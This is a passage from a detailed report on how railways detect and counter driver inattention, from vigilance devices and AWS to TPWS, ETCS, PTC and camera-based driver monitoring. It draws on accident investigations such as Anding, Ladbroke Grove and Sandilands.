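The collision at Anding, Mississippi, is the main counterexample, because the Board found that the lack of an alerter contributed to it. At about 4:15 a.m. on 10 July 2005, a northbound freight train passed a caution signal and then a stop signal at an average of 45 mph. About 400 metres later, it hit another train head-on.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) reports that for at least the previous three days, the northbound crew had worked about 11.5 hours a night and slept only about 5.5 hours a day. The Board thought fatigue had most likely reduced their attention to the signals. It could not rule out distraction, because the crew had died, there was no voice recording from the cab and doctors could not perform autopsies. It recommended alerters on the leading locomotives of all trains on lines without train protection.

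The Board listed the missing alerter as a contributing factor but concluded only that one "may have prevented" the collision. The likelihood depends on the crew's state. If neither of them could respond at all, an alerter would almost certainly have stopped the train. Under the federal formula adopted later, the alerter interval at 45 mph is 53 seconds. With a 25-second warning, the brakes would have come on within 1.6 km of the engineer's last action. The train covered nearly 5 km, in about four minutes, from the point where the crew could first see the caution signal to the stop signal.

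An alerter might have achieved nothing at Anding if the engineer was in the same state as the driver at Jumperkine or Beckwith. The Board had doubted that he could keep resetting one by reflex. But the driver at Jumperkine pressed the button at least seven times in about the last six minutes, and the driver at Beckwith responded at least eight times while, according to the company's investigators, he was asleep. Both may have become briefly more aware at each response, as the Marburg subjects did, but not enough to act on the signals. The case for an alerter at Anding is therefore strong if the crew were deeply asleep but weak if they were only drowsy.

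| | Beresfield | Beckwith | Jumperkine | Red Oak | Anding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the cab | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Time of day | 6:32 a.m. | 6:10 a.m. | 2:00 a.m. | 6:55 a.m. | 4:15 a.m. |
| Signals passed | Caution, stop | Caution, stop | Caution, stop | Caution, then a red that trains could pass slowly | Caution, stop |
| Use of the vigilance device | Second press before the light was due | At least eight late responses | Mostly late responses for 35 minutes | Three late resets | No device |
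| Last response or control movement before the crew braked or the trains collided | 42 s | Not reported | 28 s | 113 s | Not known |
| Investigators' view of the crew | Less alert, probably not asleep | Asleep | Impaired by fatigue | Both asleep | Probably fatigued, perhaps distracted |

### Sleep, drowsiness, distraction and expectation

Few SPADs resemble these accidents. The ATSB reports a review of the 976 SPADs recorded on Arc Infrastructure's network between 2010 and 2019, and the published categories cover 969 of them.

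| Category | Number | Share of all 976 |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling or other infrastructure | 660 | 68% |
| Train crew misjudged the stop | 220 | 23% |
| Movement of vehicles, such as rolling back | 49 | 5% |
| Train crew overran a limit not marked by a signal | 29 | 3% |
| Train crew missed the signal completely | 11 | 1% |

In 535 of the infrastructure cases, a signal had gone back to red as the train approached. Crews completely missed a signal only about once a year, but these events can be among the most dangerous because the driver isn't trying to stop.

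The categories describe what the train and the signal did, not the driver's state, so a tired driver can easily be counted among those who misjudged the stop. At Moondyne in 2016, a driver braked too late for a red signal and stopped only 100 to 120 metres from the train ahead. The driver had slept badly and reported feeling tired. The company found too little evidence to blame fatigue, and the ATSB classes the event as a misjudgement. The British database described earlier records causes, but its percentages cannot be applied to the Australian figures because the two systems count different things.

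Distraction is easiest to establish when the driver survives and had an obvious competing task. At Darrine, Western Australia, in 2017, a driver was inspecting a passing train for loose loads and defects, as the job required, and did not look at a stop signal. The train ran about 2.8 km past the signal before stopping, and the driver learned of the mistake only from the controller. The driver reported no fatigue. A distracted driver may respond to a vigilance device as promptly as usual, in which case the recorder would not show the slower responses seen at Jumperkine.

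Distraction can also affect two people at once. At Dry Creek, South Australia, in 2011, a trainee and a supervising driver both missed a caution signal. The supervisor was doing paperwork, and the trainee knew the route poorly and expected a clear run. At Placentia, California, in 2002, an engineer and a conductor missed a signal because they were concentrating on their conversation, according to the NTSB.

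A driver with a wrong expectation may see the signal and still act wrongly. At Yass Junction, New South Wales, in 2010, a driver had a signal allowing the train to proceed slowly onto track that might be occupied. The driver knew the rule but did not expect another train so close, probably because controllers had previously warned of such trains, and went too fast to stop in time. This was not a SPAD. A device that made the driver more alert might not have helped.

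Sleep and drowsiness are hard to tell apart. The drivers at Beckwith and Jumperkine responded late to the device and missed both signals. Investigators concluded that one was asleep and the other impaired by fatigue, partly because the first driver survived and reported having been asleep. The Marburg recordings suggest that the distinction may matter less than it seems, since people in the chamber moved between light sleep and brief wakefulness within a minute. Throttle movements don't reliably distinguish the two states either. After a collision at Macdona, Texas, in 2004, the Board described both throttle movements and alerter resets as "highly practiced, nearly reflexive, motor responses".

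One cause can also lead to another. At Hurlstone Park in Sydney in 2013, the senior of two drivers on a freight train fell asleep before a caution signal and two stop signals, probably after relaxing because he did not expect to stop there. The trainee beside him was also not fully alert and missed the first two signals. An investigator who had to name a single cause could justify choosing expectation, sleep or drowsiness.

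### What accident records leave out

A working vigilance device applies the emergency brake soon after the driver stops responding. A train with such a device will therefore seldom collide unless the driver kept responding, or stopped responding too late for the timer to run out before the collision. The records of nearly all these accidents should contain responses, however well the device works.

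Suppose, with invented figures, that drivers nod off 1,000 times on the approach to a stop signal. In 900 cases the alarm wakes the driver properly and the driver stops the train. In another 90 the driver does not respond and the device stops the train. In the other 10 the driver keeps responding and passes the signal. The device has prevented 99% of the SPADs, but every driver who passed the signal was responding to it. The same accident records would be just as likely if the device had prevented only 10%.

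Accident reports can show that drivers are able to respond to a vigilance device and still miss signals, and sometimes how this happened, but not how often the device fails. A long list of similar cases does not help much in estimating that frequency, because the ATSB chose earlier investigations for comparison based on their resemblance to Jumperkine.

The device's successes are much harder to find. When an alarm wakes a driver who then sees the next signal, the only trace may be one late response on a recorder that nobody has reason to examine. Forced stops are easier to count. In a study cited by the NTSB, Oman and Liu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that alerters stopped trains on one large American freight railroad only four times in the first half of 2006. They estimated that this would amount to several dozen stops a year nationally. The low number could mean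 that alarms wake nearly everyone, that drowsy engineers keep resetting them, or that engineers rarely fall deeply asleep. In some of the stops, the engineer may have been awake but busy.

The accident figures are just as ambiguous without knowing how many trains have alerters. A working group of the Federal Railroad Administration found that a lack of alertness had probably contributed to nearly 30% of collisions over five years. About 70% of the locomotives in those collisions had alerters. If *a* is the share of accident locomotives with alerters, and *m* is the share of all running done by locomotives with them, then the risk with an alerter relative to the risk without one is

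R = [a / (1 − a)] / [m / (1 − m)]

In about 2003, 67.6% of Union Pacific's locomotives had alerters. If equipped locomotives also did 67.6% of the running nationally, R would be 1.1, which suggests that alerters made no difference. But railroads probably fitted alerters first to the locomotives that ran furthest. If equipped locomotives did 90% of the running, R would be 0.26, so an alerter would have cut the risk by about three quarters. Both estimates assume that trains with and without alerters ran on similar lines and at similar times of day, which is doubtful.

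Some of the device's failures are missing from the records too. The Beresfield inquiry found that FreightCorp, which operated both coal trains, had received no SPAD reports in the previous year from places where the signals worked automatically. Every report appeared to come from a place where a signaller controlled the signals. The New South Wales Department of Transport suspected under-reporting. A crew who dozed past an automatic red signal and then found the line clear might not report it, or even know it had happened. To estimate how often the device succeeds and fails, a railway would need to find the late responses in recorder data from ordinary night runs and check what the driver did at the next caution signal.

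## Train protection that does not depend on attention

Vigilance devices and AWS brake the train only if the driver doesn't respond. Train protection checks the train rather than the driver's response, so it works even if the driver is asleep, distracted or convinced that the signal is green.

Train protection limits how far a train can run because of a driver's lapse, so it doesn't need to measure attention. It does not make lapses rarer, and it differs from a check on the driver, which is meant to catch a lapse before it does harm. In *Combining Human Factors Methods with Transport Data Recordings*, Walker and Strathie examined AWS responses on three journeys between Ipswich and Felixstowe. The drivers answered all 21 horns and pressed the button another 22 times with no horn to cancel. They would get a perfect score on a check of acknowledgement. None of these presses would have affected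 train protection, which would have acted only if the train had approached a red signal too fast or passed it.

### How the British system stops a train

In Britain's Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), pairs of wire loops between the rails transmit only while the signal ahead is red. One loop in each pair arms the equipment on the train and the other triggers it.

At the signal itself the two loops lie together, so the train detects both at once and makes an emergency stop whatever its speed. A few hundred metres before the signal there is usually another pair, with a gap between the loops. The arming loop starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the trigger loop before the timer runs out, the brakes apply. The speed that triggers them is

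v = L / T

where L is the gap and T is the timer setting, which is 0.974 seconds on passenger trains and 1.218 seconds on freight trains. A gap of 20 metres catches passenger trains above 46 mph and freight trains, which take longer to stop, above 37 mph.

Suppose this pair lies 350 metres before the signal, the overlap beyond the signal is 183 metres long, and emergency braking slows a passenger train at 1.2 metres per second squared.

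| Speed of the train | Loops that trigger the brakes | Where the train stops |
|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | At the signal | 170 m past the signal, just inside the overlap |
| 60 mph | Before the signal | 50 m before the signal |
| 75 mph | Before the signal | 120 m past the signal, inside the overlap |
| 100 mph | Before the signal | 480 m past the signal, far outside the overlap |

Real trains would stop a little further on, because brakes take a second or two to reach full force. TPWS therefore often lets a train pass the red signal, but stops it before it can reach another train. The standard layout can't do this for the fastest trains, so some signals have an extra pair of loops further back, which allows TPWS to stop trains in time from speeds of up to about 100 mph. The railway installed TPWS mainly at signals that protect junctions, and left many signals on plain track without it.

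### Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999, a driver who had qualified about two weeks earlier left London Paddington, passed a yellow signal and then a red one at about 41 mph, and collided head-on with a high-speed train at Ladbroke Grove. Thirty-one people died. The driver must have acknowledged the AWS horn for the red signal.

Lord Cullen's public inquiry concluded that a poor view of the signal and low sunlight had probably led the driver to believe he could proceed. A vigilance device would not correct such a belief. Drivers had passed this signal at red eight times in the previous six years, so the railway had good reason to doubt that they would reliably stop there. Walker and Strathie cite Cullen's inquiry as one of several that discussed how AWS could confuse drivers.

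TPWS would very probably have prevented the collision. At the emergency braking rate used above, a train needs about 140 metres to stop from 41 mph, and the two trains met several hundred metres beyond the signal. The government had already made regulations requiring train protection in August 1999, two months before Ladbroke Grove, but the accident made delay much harder to defend. In 2001 a joint inquiry by Cullen and John Uff, who had led the Southall inquiry, supported TPWS as an interim measure and recommended a more capable European system for the fastest lines. The railway had largely finished installing TPWS by the end of 2003.

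### Continuous supervision

That more capable system is the European Train Control System (ETCS), which supervises speed continuously, whereas TPWS checks it at one or two places. Trackside equipment sends the train a movement authority, which sets how far it may go, along with the gradients and speed limits on the way. The train tracks its position by measuring its wheels' rotation, and corrects this estimate whenever it crosses a transponder in the track. Its computer repeatedly uses the remaining distance to calculate the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time. These speeds form a braking curve when plotted against distance.

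If the brakes take *t* seconds to act and then slow the train at a rate *a*, the highest safe speed at a distance *d* from the stopping point is

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With the ordinary braking rate used earlier (0.6 metres per second squared) and a 3-second delay, the speed limit is 94 mph a mile from the red signal, 65 mph at 800 metres, 45 mph at 400 metres and 21 mph at 100 metres. A driver running at 100 mph would reach the limit 1.8 km from the red signal, about 190 metres before the yellow signal. ETCS shows the driver the falling limit, gives a warning, and then brakes the train if the driver doesn't slow down.

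American railroads use Positive Train Control (PTC). Congress required it in 2008, after an engineer passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and 25 people died. Railroads completed it on the required lines at the end of 2020. A computer on the locomotive combines satellite positioning, a stored map of the track and signal information received by radio. It predicts where the train could stop, warns the engineer and then applies the brakes. PTC also enforces speed limits and keeps trains out of work zones. But where a train is allowed to follow another slowly, as at Red Oak, PTC generally limits its speed and leaves the engineer to stop short of the train ahead.

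### Fewer collisions from a similar number of SPADs

British trains had roughly 600 SPADs a year in the late 1990s and fewer than 400 by the middle of the next decade. Walker and Strathie note that the rate fell at first after TPWS was introduced and then hardly changed. The rate in the last quarter of 2012 was the same or nearly the same as in seven earlier reporting periods since 2005. RSSB counted 306 SPADs in 2024/25, which suggests that little has changed since.

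TPWS could never have eliminated SPADs, because the loops at the signal act only once the train has reached it. But the risk depends on more than the count:

risk = N × p × c × h

Here N is the number of SPADs, p is the chance that the train runs beyond the overlap, c is the chance that it then hits another train, and h is the average harm in a collision. TPWS mostly reduces p. In an invented example, if 30 of 300 trains ran beyond the overlap without TPWS and only 3 of 300 did with it, the risk would fall by 90% while the number of SPADs stayed at 300.

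RSSB estimates that SPAD risk in 2024/25 was 52% of its 2006 level. This comparison understates the effect of TPWS because most of the equipment was already installed by 2006. RSSB's earlier series, which began in 2001, showed a much steeper fall while TPWS was being installed. For both series, RSSB used the circumstances of each SPAD to estimate what might have happened.

Fatal collisions provide a cruder check. Between March 1989 and October 1999, at least four collisions after SPADs killed passengers, at Purley, Watford Junction, Southall and Ladbroke Grove. At that rate, Britain would have had seven or eight more in the next twenty years, but it had none. If the underlying rate had not changed, the chance of this would be less than one in a thousand. Counting from a period that ends with a disaster somewhat exaggerates the contrast, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. TPWS was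 not the only reason for the improvement, however. The 1999 regulations also required operators to withdraw old carriages that gave passengers little protection in a collision, and companies were improving signals and driver training in the same years.

SPADs have recently been rising, according to the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which regulates safety on Britain's railways, while the number of high-risk events has stayed relatively stable. The ORR wants companies to record the causes better, including slippery rails. The rise may not mean that passengers are in more danger, but it means the railway is depending more often on train protection, which not every signal has.

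### Signals, junctions and slippery rails

The signal that the Corby train passed near Elstow may not have had TPWS. Dave Calfe, general secretary of the drivers' union Aslef, says in the Morning Star's *Driver past red signal at 76mph moments before hitting back of train* that TPWS would have prevented the collision if the railway had installed it there.

The recorded speeds support him. Loops at the signal could have stopped the train from 58 mph in about 280 metres. The train would have needed nearly 500 metres to accelerate from 58 to 76 mph, even at 0.5 metres per second squared, which is brisk for a train at that speed, and it covered another 280 metres under braking. The standing train was therefore probably at least 750 metres beyond the signal. Railnews' *Bedford crash train had passed red signal* (2026) reports that it was there only because its own AWS had developed a fault and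 applied the brakes. Unnecessary braking by safety equipment can therefore leave a train where the next driver doesn't expect one.

TPWS also does little to stop a driver taking a junction too fast. Its loops at a signal stop transmitting once the signal allows the train to proceed, even if the route ahead has a much lower speed limit. RAIB's *Report 10/2024* (2024) describes a train that went too fast through Spital Junction in Peterborough, 13 months after a similar incident there. One could add loops or change their settings, but ORR (2023) records the argument that this can affect train performance or create other safety problems, because trains of very different weights and braking power share the same signals. On that argument, the truly effective solution is ETCS or another system that supervises speed from the cab, and nothing else is reasonably practicable until one is installed.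 Railway-News' *ORR calls for safety focus as rail industry undergoes reform* (2026) reports that ORR was still asking for greater urgency over speeding in July 2026.

ETCS depends on the grip between wheel and rail as much as a driver does, so a train may still slide past its stopping point even if the system applies the brakes at the right moment. The Cambrian lines in Wales have ETCS, and two passenger trains collided on them near Talerddig in October 2024, killing a passenger. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* attributes the accident to slippery rails on an autumn evening, sanding equipment that did not operate, and the speed at which one train approached the passing loop.

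### Starting again after the brakes apply

After TPWS stops a train, it holds the brakes on for about a minute, and then the driver can release them. The rules require a driver who has passed a red signal to stay put and speak to the signaller, but TPWS cannot enforce this. A driver who hasn't realised what happened may blame a fault, or their own slow response to AWS, and drive on, which British railways call "reset and continue".

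After TPWS stops a train that has passed a signal at danger, the decision to carry on is made by the driver, who has just missed or misread that signal. The loops that stopped the train are now behind it, and there may be no more before the junction. A train that stopped 120 metres past the signal has only about 60 metres of overlap left. If there are no more loops and the driver carries on, TPWS will only have delayed a collision by a minute or so, unless the signaller notices and reaches the driver by radio.

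Older cab panels made the mistake easier because the same lamp lit whether AWS or TPWS had applied the brakes. Newer panels show which system acted, and a recorded voice tells a driver who has passed a red signal to contact the signaller. This still relies on the driver's attention, but the message is easier to take in because the train is stationary and the message has only one meaning. ETCS goes further. After it stops a train for passing the end of its movement authority, the driver must acknowledge the stop and then either obtain a new authority or use an override, which the rules allow only with the signaller's permission.

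### The Dutch gap below 40 km/h

The most widespread protection system in the Netherlands, ATB-EG, sends speed limits to the train through the rails. The lowest limit is 40 km/h, and below that speed the system does not stop a train from passing a red signal. This gap led to about 200 SPADs a year. A collision at 40 km/h can still injure many people, and trains run slowly mostly around large stations, where many routes cross.

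A warning system called ORBIT was intended to fill much of this gap. It uses satellite positioning and mobile data to warn the driver when a train is approaching a red signal too fast. It can't brake the train, and it may fail to warn the driver if it loses its position or data connection. *To Beep or Not to Beep*, by Van der Weide, Schreibers and Weeda, describes tests with 17 drivers in a simulator and four weeks of ordinary service on one route.

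ORBIT identified hazardous approaches effectively, and the drivers accepted it. They preferred speech to a tone, and wanted warnings to be infrequent and late, leaving just enough time to react. A late warning is riskier if the driver hesitates, but unlike the AWS horn, it spares drivers who were about to brake anyway. The trial produced some unnecessary warnings, and van der Weide and colleagues thought minor changes to the algorithm would reduce them.

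The trial could not show whether ORBIT prevents SPADs. At 200 SPADs a year, the whole country would have about 15 in four weeks, and a single route one or two at most. NS, the main Dutch passenger operator, later put ORBIT into regular service. Over the same period ProRail, which manages the track, was adding beacons at signals to brake slow trains approaching a red, so changes in the national SPAD count can't show how much ORBIT contributed.

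### Whether protection makes drivers less careful

Drivers who know that the train will stop itself may take less care. This would make the railway less safe overall only if the extra lapses outweighed the ones that protection catches. Suppose that lapses become *k* times as frequent, that a share *u* of the original danger lies in places without protection, and that protection fails to catch a share *q* of lapses elsewhere. The railway is still safer than before as long as

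k < 1 / [u + (1 − u)q]

If protection covers every signal and misses 5% of lapses, drivers would have to lapse twenty times as often to cancel the benefit. If 30% of the danger lies outside its coverage, they would only have to lapse three times as often. The objection is therefore much more serious for a system with gaps in its coverage than for one that covers every signal.

The British figures are mild evidence that drivers did not come to rely on TPWS. If they had, SPADs should have become more common, because the loops at the signal don't prevent them. Instead, SPADs fell and then stayed level for years. The loops before the signal do prevent some SPADs and could have hidden a small increase in lapses. But TPWS gives drivers little to rely on in any case, because it provides no information while they are driving correctly, and an intervention at a red signal leads to an investigation.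 The recent rise in SPADs could be a late sign of reliance, though slippery rails might also explain it.

ETCS and PTC give drivers much more information to rely on. *Literature review on cognitive impacts of cab warning systems and train control*, by Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues, covers 46 studies of cab equipment. In an eye-tracking study by Naghiyev and colleagues, drivers using ETCS spent considerably more time watching the speedometer and less time looking outside than drivers with conventional signals. Some waited for alerts and reacted, while others planned ahead. In another study, Dutch drivers found the work notably easier with ETCS than with the older ATB system, and very experienced drivers reported being bored.

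A driver looking at the display under ETCS can still be attentive, because the display shows the information that signals used to give. American engineers said that they had to follow the PTC display closely to stay within the braking curve and avoid an automatic stop. The protection system therefore drew their attention away from the track, where they might have seen a person or an obstacle. Users of one American system said that they looked at the screen less after three weeks to a month, but others noticed no change even with long experience.

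The clearest evidence of reliance concerns drivers who move between lines with protection and lines without it. Rad and colleagues cite interviews by Safar and colleagues, which suggest that American engineers used to cab signals may forget that they have left the equipped area and wait for a slow-down alarm that will not sound. This kind of lapse counts most in the formula above, and it gives railways a reason to extend protection outward from one area, as some Dutch research recommended, instead of equipping scattered stretches. Most of the evidence in the review comes from interviews, simulators and eye tracking, which show where drivers look and how the work feels to them, but not how often they would miss a signal if the protection failed.

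Such failures occur, and a careful driver may not be able to make up for them. RAIB has begun a preliminary examination of an ETCS failure near Welshpool on 15 September 2026, which it classes as wrong-side, meaning the fault made the system less safe instead of stopping trains. Welshpool is on the Cambrian lines, where drivers take their instructions from the cab display because ETCS replaced the lineside signals. If the display gives a train too much authority, the driver has no lineside signal to check it against.

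## Redesigned prompts and monitoring of the driver's body

A railway without train protection still depends on the driver's attention. After the Beresfield collision, Haworth and colleagues accepted that New South Wales could not feasibly install collision-prevention technology across its network, so they looked for ways to improve the vigilance device. They found problems with the location and colour of its lights, with its sounds and with how it used both. They recommended improvements that they judged would "reduce but not eliminate" the possibility of a similar accident.

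Their caution seems right. Clearer lights and sounds help a driver who fails to notice a prompt, but at Beresfield the crew made their last button press before the light was due. To make crews attend to the line, a designer would have to change the task the device requires of them.

### Making the response harder to automate

At Marburg, drowsy people learned to wake just long enough to release a pedal. The prompts came at regular times, the movement never changed, and the right response never depended on anything outside the cab. A designer could change any of these. The comparison below is reasoning from the Marburg results, and trials might contradict it.

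If the interval were unpredictable, drivers could no longer wake just ahead of the prompt. The device would also have to ignore early presses, or a driver could press every 15 seconds and never get a prompt. Even then, the device would do little about a driver who waits for the alarm, as the driver at Jumperkine mostly did, because such a driver could wake at the sound, press the button and doze off again.

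The Beresfield inquiry wanted a device that required varied responses. It might show a number and require the driver to press the matching button. A fixed movement would no longer be enough, so the driver would have to pay attention to the prompt, though not to the signals. *Towards cooperative management of fatigue and vigilance in railway operations*, by Berdal, Gadmer and Richard, describes a milder version that Alstom developed for trams. It accepts ordinary use of the controls as a response but filters out repetitions of the same command. When the driver lets the tram coast, which is normal practice for saving energy, there are no commands to count and the standard device takes over. Berdal and colleagues object that the system still treats activity as vigilance.

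Mok (2024) reports in *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* that some Australian drivers have had to do mental tasks such as calculations. A driver who can do a sum is awake, but may be looking at the sum instead of the line. Mok also cites research suggesting that drivers get used to such tasks, which then stop keeping them alert.

Asking the driver about the line itself comes closer to testing attention. Pro-Active AWS, the experimental version mentioned earlier, in effect made the driver report what the approaching signal was showing. McLeod and colleagues thought this could help prevent the usual decline in vigilance, but they based that view on research into watch-keeping, not on results from trains.

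At Purley and Watford Junction, one button cancelled the horn whatever the signal showed. If the drivers had needed to choose between yellow and red, they would have had to look, remember or guess. Asking for the signal's colour would also help a driver who mistakes a signal warning for a speed-limit warning. But it would not help a driver who correctly answers "yellow" and then fails to brake because the next signal usually clears.

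The value of a question depends on how often an inattentive driver gets it right. In the earlier example, a driver was drowsy 20% of the time, and a timely reset reduced the probability of drowsiness only to 19.9%. Suppose instead that the driver answers a question correctly 98% of the time when alert and 40% when drowsy (these figures are also invented). A correct answer then reduces the probability of drowsiness to 9%, and a wrong one raises it to 88%. If nearly every horn on a route means a yellow signal, a drowsy driver could do much better than 40% by always answering "yellow", and the question would lose most of its value.

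The equipment also needs the right answer to check the driver's response against. The AWS magnets indicate only whether the signal is green, so AWS alone could not distinguish a correct "yellow" from a mistaken one. A railway could send the train more information, but a train that receives a red indication could also enforce a safe speed. Checked questions may therefore be most useful for measuring how attentive drivers are, while train protection deals with their lapses.

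### Forty-five questions at 30 mph

The Transport Research Laboratory, a British research organisation, tested spoken questions with RSSB. *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers* (Robinson, Waters and colleagues, 2015) analysed results from nine qualified drivers who drove the same simulated route twice, on different days. Each drive covered 47 miles at no more than 30 mph, with no station stops, and took about two hours. On one drive, an experimenter asked 45 questions over the intercom, one every mile. Some were about the instruments or emergency procedures, and one was about what the last signal had shown. Drivers could decline to answer if they were busy.

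The drivers felt more alert with the questions. Their score for feelings such as "lively" and "energetic" rose from 1.7 to 5.2 out of 8, and their average workload rating also rose, from 45.6 to 57.1. Sleepiness reached 4.3 on a nine-point scale with the questions and 5.5 without them, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.11).

Robinson and colleagues found that the questions made no significant difference to speed control, to reactions to people working beside the track, or to how often drivers noticed that an AWS sound was missing. Drivers failed to notice many of the missing sounds on both drives. All nine noticed a level crossing with its barriers still up, and the questions did not significantly change how quickly they reacted.

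The questions may still have had an effect that the experiment was too crude to detect. The route was unfamiliar, which may have kept the drivers alert on both drives, and motivated people can make up for a dull task by trying harder, at least for a while. The simulator was a training model that recorded reaction times coarsely, and some reactions probably depended on how well the driver could see a pixelated object in the distance. The researchers fitted the drivers with heart monitors but discarded the data after getting readings as high as 2,136 beats a minute. They suspected the electrodes had dried out on drivers who weren't sweating.

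Even the change in how drivers felt may have had little to do with the content of the questions, since another person was talking to them every two minutes and ordinary conversation might have roused them just as well. The researchers did not use the accuracy of the answers as a measure, so the experiment cannot show whether a wrong answer is a sign of inattention.

The drivers liked the questions in the simulator but said they would not want them in service. Their objection is worth taking seriously because, according to Berdal and colleagues, concentrating is tiring, so a system that constantly engages the driver may improve performance for a while but worsen fatigue later.

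Robinson and colleagues also considered a method from sonar and baggage screening, in which the equipment occasionally shows the operator an artificial target, such as the image of a weapon in a suitcase. Sonar operators detected significantly more targets when they received artificial ones along with feedback on their performance. The equivalent for train drivers would be projecting false red or yellow signals onto the view ahead. This would directly test whether drivers notice signals, but the researchers dropped the idea because the simulator would have needed too much work. On a real line, the railway would have to make sure that no driver ever dismissed a real signal as a test.

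### Measuring the driver's body

A sensor can monitor drivers without requiring them to do anything. RSSB's *Driver vigilance devices*, a review that ran from 2000 to 2002, identified three devices as suitable for British railways. *Driver vigilance devices* by Whitlock, Pethick and Mills (2005) covered both existing devices and proposed ways of measuring a driver's readiness. According to Mok, the RSSB review considered thirteen technologies, and railways had not yet used any of the three it favoured. A device had to accommodate turbans, be ready within five minutes and work while the driver looked down at a cab display. The review also warned against relying on head nodding, because microsleeps can occur without it.

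The review's scale of readiness separated a driver who is drowsy from one who is alert but not attending to the train. Most body sensors are designed to detect drowsiness. Heart rate is easy to measure, but Berdal and colleagues point out that it cannot distinguish stress about the train from stress about home. Brain recordings are more direct but usually require a cumbersome headset, and skin measurements are very noisy in real conditions. Cameras can track the eyes without touching the driver.

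Researchers disagree about which measure of fatigue to trust. In *Types, Risk Factors, Consequences, and Detection Methods of Train Driver Fatigue*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2022) call brain recordings the most promising of the biological methods and warn that drivers often misjudge their own fatigue. Åkerstedt, who recorded brain activity in working cabs, prefers the person's own rating.

The German Aerospace Center compared several signals in the same drivers. The table gives results from the simulator study by Bosch and colleagues described earlier. It compares the 14 drivers' first run with their third, which they drove after the memory task had tired them. An effect size of 0 means that increases and decreases balanced out, and 1 means that every driver changed in the same direction.

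| Measure | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate variability | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Self-reported sleepiness | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Missed reminders from the dead-man's handle | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Blink duration | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Skin conductance peaks | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Slow (theta) waves at the front of the brain | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Reaction time to objects on the track | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Breathing rate | 0.27 | 0.23 |

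Only heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, changed by a statistically significant amount. The direction of the change is unclear because Bosch and colleagues predicted that it would rise with fatigue and reported that it fell, but also stated that every measure changed as expected. The direction matters for design because an alarm based on the wrong one would sound when drivers were alert.

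Some of the p-values are also hard to reconcile with the effect sizes. In 14 people, an effect of 0.62 would normally give a p-value near 0.05, not 0.57. Because the third run always came last, the change in the heart may also have resulted partly from sitting still for a long time. Bosch and colleagues consider heart rate variability and blink duration the most promising measures for use in a cab and have repeated the experiment with six drivers in real-world conditions. The simulator results justify that further work, but they do not yet justify an alarm based on these measures.

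### From 65 seconds to 2

Mok proposes a system for British main-line passenger trains in which an infrared camera would track the driver's eyes and head, and a motor would shake the seat if the eyes closed. Mok calculates that for a sleeping driver whom a beep cannot wake, the delay would fall from 65 seconds to 2. At 125 mph, that would cut the distance the train travels during the delay from 3.6 km to about 110 metres.

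The 65 seconds are the 5 seconds before the present device starts monitoring plus the 60 before it applies the brakes. The 2 seconds are 1.8 seconds for the camera to identify a problem plus a little for transmission. The 1.8-second figure comes from research on car drivers who looked away from the road, and Mok applies it to closed eyes too. One proposed sign of fatigue is that the driver's eyes are closed more than 30% of the time, which a camera can't establish in 2 seconds.

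The two figures also measure different things, since 65 seconds is the time until the train starts braking and 2 seconds is only the time until the seat shakes. Mok does not connect the camera to the brakes, because a fault in such a critical system could be catastrophic. The 2-second figure therefore applies only if the driver wakes at once and stays awake. If the driver keeps dozing off, staff in a control centre check the alarms and contact the driver, which Mok estimates would take 129 seconds in all. A train at 125 mph would travel 7.2 km in that time. If the driver has collapsed, the delay before braking is still 65 seconds.

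In another respect, the calculation understates the camera's benefit. A drowsy driver who keeps resetting the present device may never trigger its alarm, so the right comparison for that driver is between a shaking seat and no alarm.

False alarms could be a serious problem. Mok would require the system to stay silent in at least 90% of the minutes in which it has nothing to detect, a standard taken from a prototype for road vehicles. A system that only just met this standard would give an alert driver six false alarms an hour. If a driver had one microsleep in five hours at the controls, and the system had a 90% chance of catching it, there would be about 30 false alarms for each real one. For half of its alarms to be genuine, the system would have to stay silent in 99.7% of the minutes without a microsleep. Drivers would quickly learn to dismiss an alarm that was nearly always wrong, and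 that habit made AWS dangerous.

Mok also estimates that the system would reduce fatal train accidents in Britain by 20.7%, assuming that the software never fails and every driver uses it on every journey. But Mok recommends that use be voluntary and that drivers be able to switch the system off. The estimate combines European accident figures with the causes of British SPADs. It does not account for train protection, which already prevents many of those SPADs from becoming accidents.

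### Sandilands

Tram drivers in Britain drive by sight, as road drivers do, and before 2017 British tramways had no equipment to enforce speed limits. RAIB's *Overturning of a tram at Sandilands junction, Croydon* (2017) describes an accident on the dark, wet morning of 9 November 2016. A tram with 69 passengers left a series of tunnels at 78 km/h and entered a curve with a 20 km/h limit at 73 km/h. It overturned, as it would have at any speed above 49 km/h, killing seven people and seriously injuring 19.

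The driver had taken that curve at least 693 times in under two years. He had almost nothing to do for about 49 seconds before reaching it, the longest such stretch on the network, and the dark tunnels had no distinctive features to remind him where to brake. RAIB concluded that he had most likely lost awareness of the driving task for a time, possibly because of a microsleep. When he became aware again, he may have been confused about where he was and which way he was going.

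According to Mok, there was still downward pressure on the power and brake controller as the tram approached the junction, so the dead-man's control did not activate. Mok says the driver had lost consciousness, which is more definite than RAIB's finding. RAIB observed that the Croydon trams, like most trams and trains in the world, had no device that could reliably detect a loss of awareness.

A vigilance device with a one-minute interval might not have prompted him in 49 seconds. The usual French tram device would have required about four responses, but the driver at Rouen had responded to one without seeing the tram ahead.

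RAIB recommended that tramways look for systems that could reliably detect a driver's state of attention and respond automatically with an alarm, the brakes or both. Croydon had already fitted its trams with Guardian, a camera system made by Seeing Machines that tracks the driver's eyes, face and head. If it detects drowsiness or distraction, it sounds an alarm, shakes the seat and alerts the operator.

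### Evidence from the Croydon cameras

Stewart (2020), writing for the regulator ORR, explains why Croydon did not connect Guardian to the brakes. The system had no safety rating, so nobody could have certified the combination. It also could not distinguish an inattentive driver from one who was properly watching something to the side, and the operators thought unnecessary braking in city streets would do more harm than good. London's transport authority, TfL, had compared Guardian with a rival system that did connect to the tram's controls, but its supplier could not install it without interfering with those controls.

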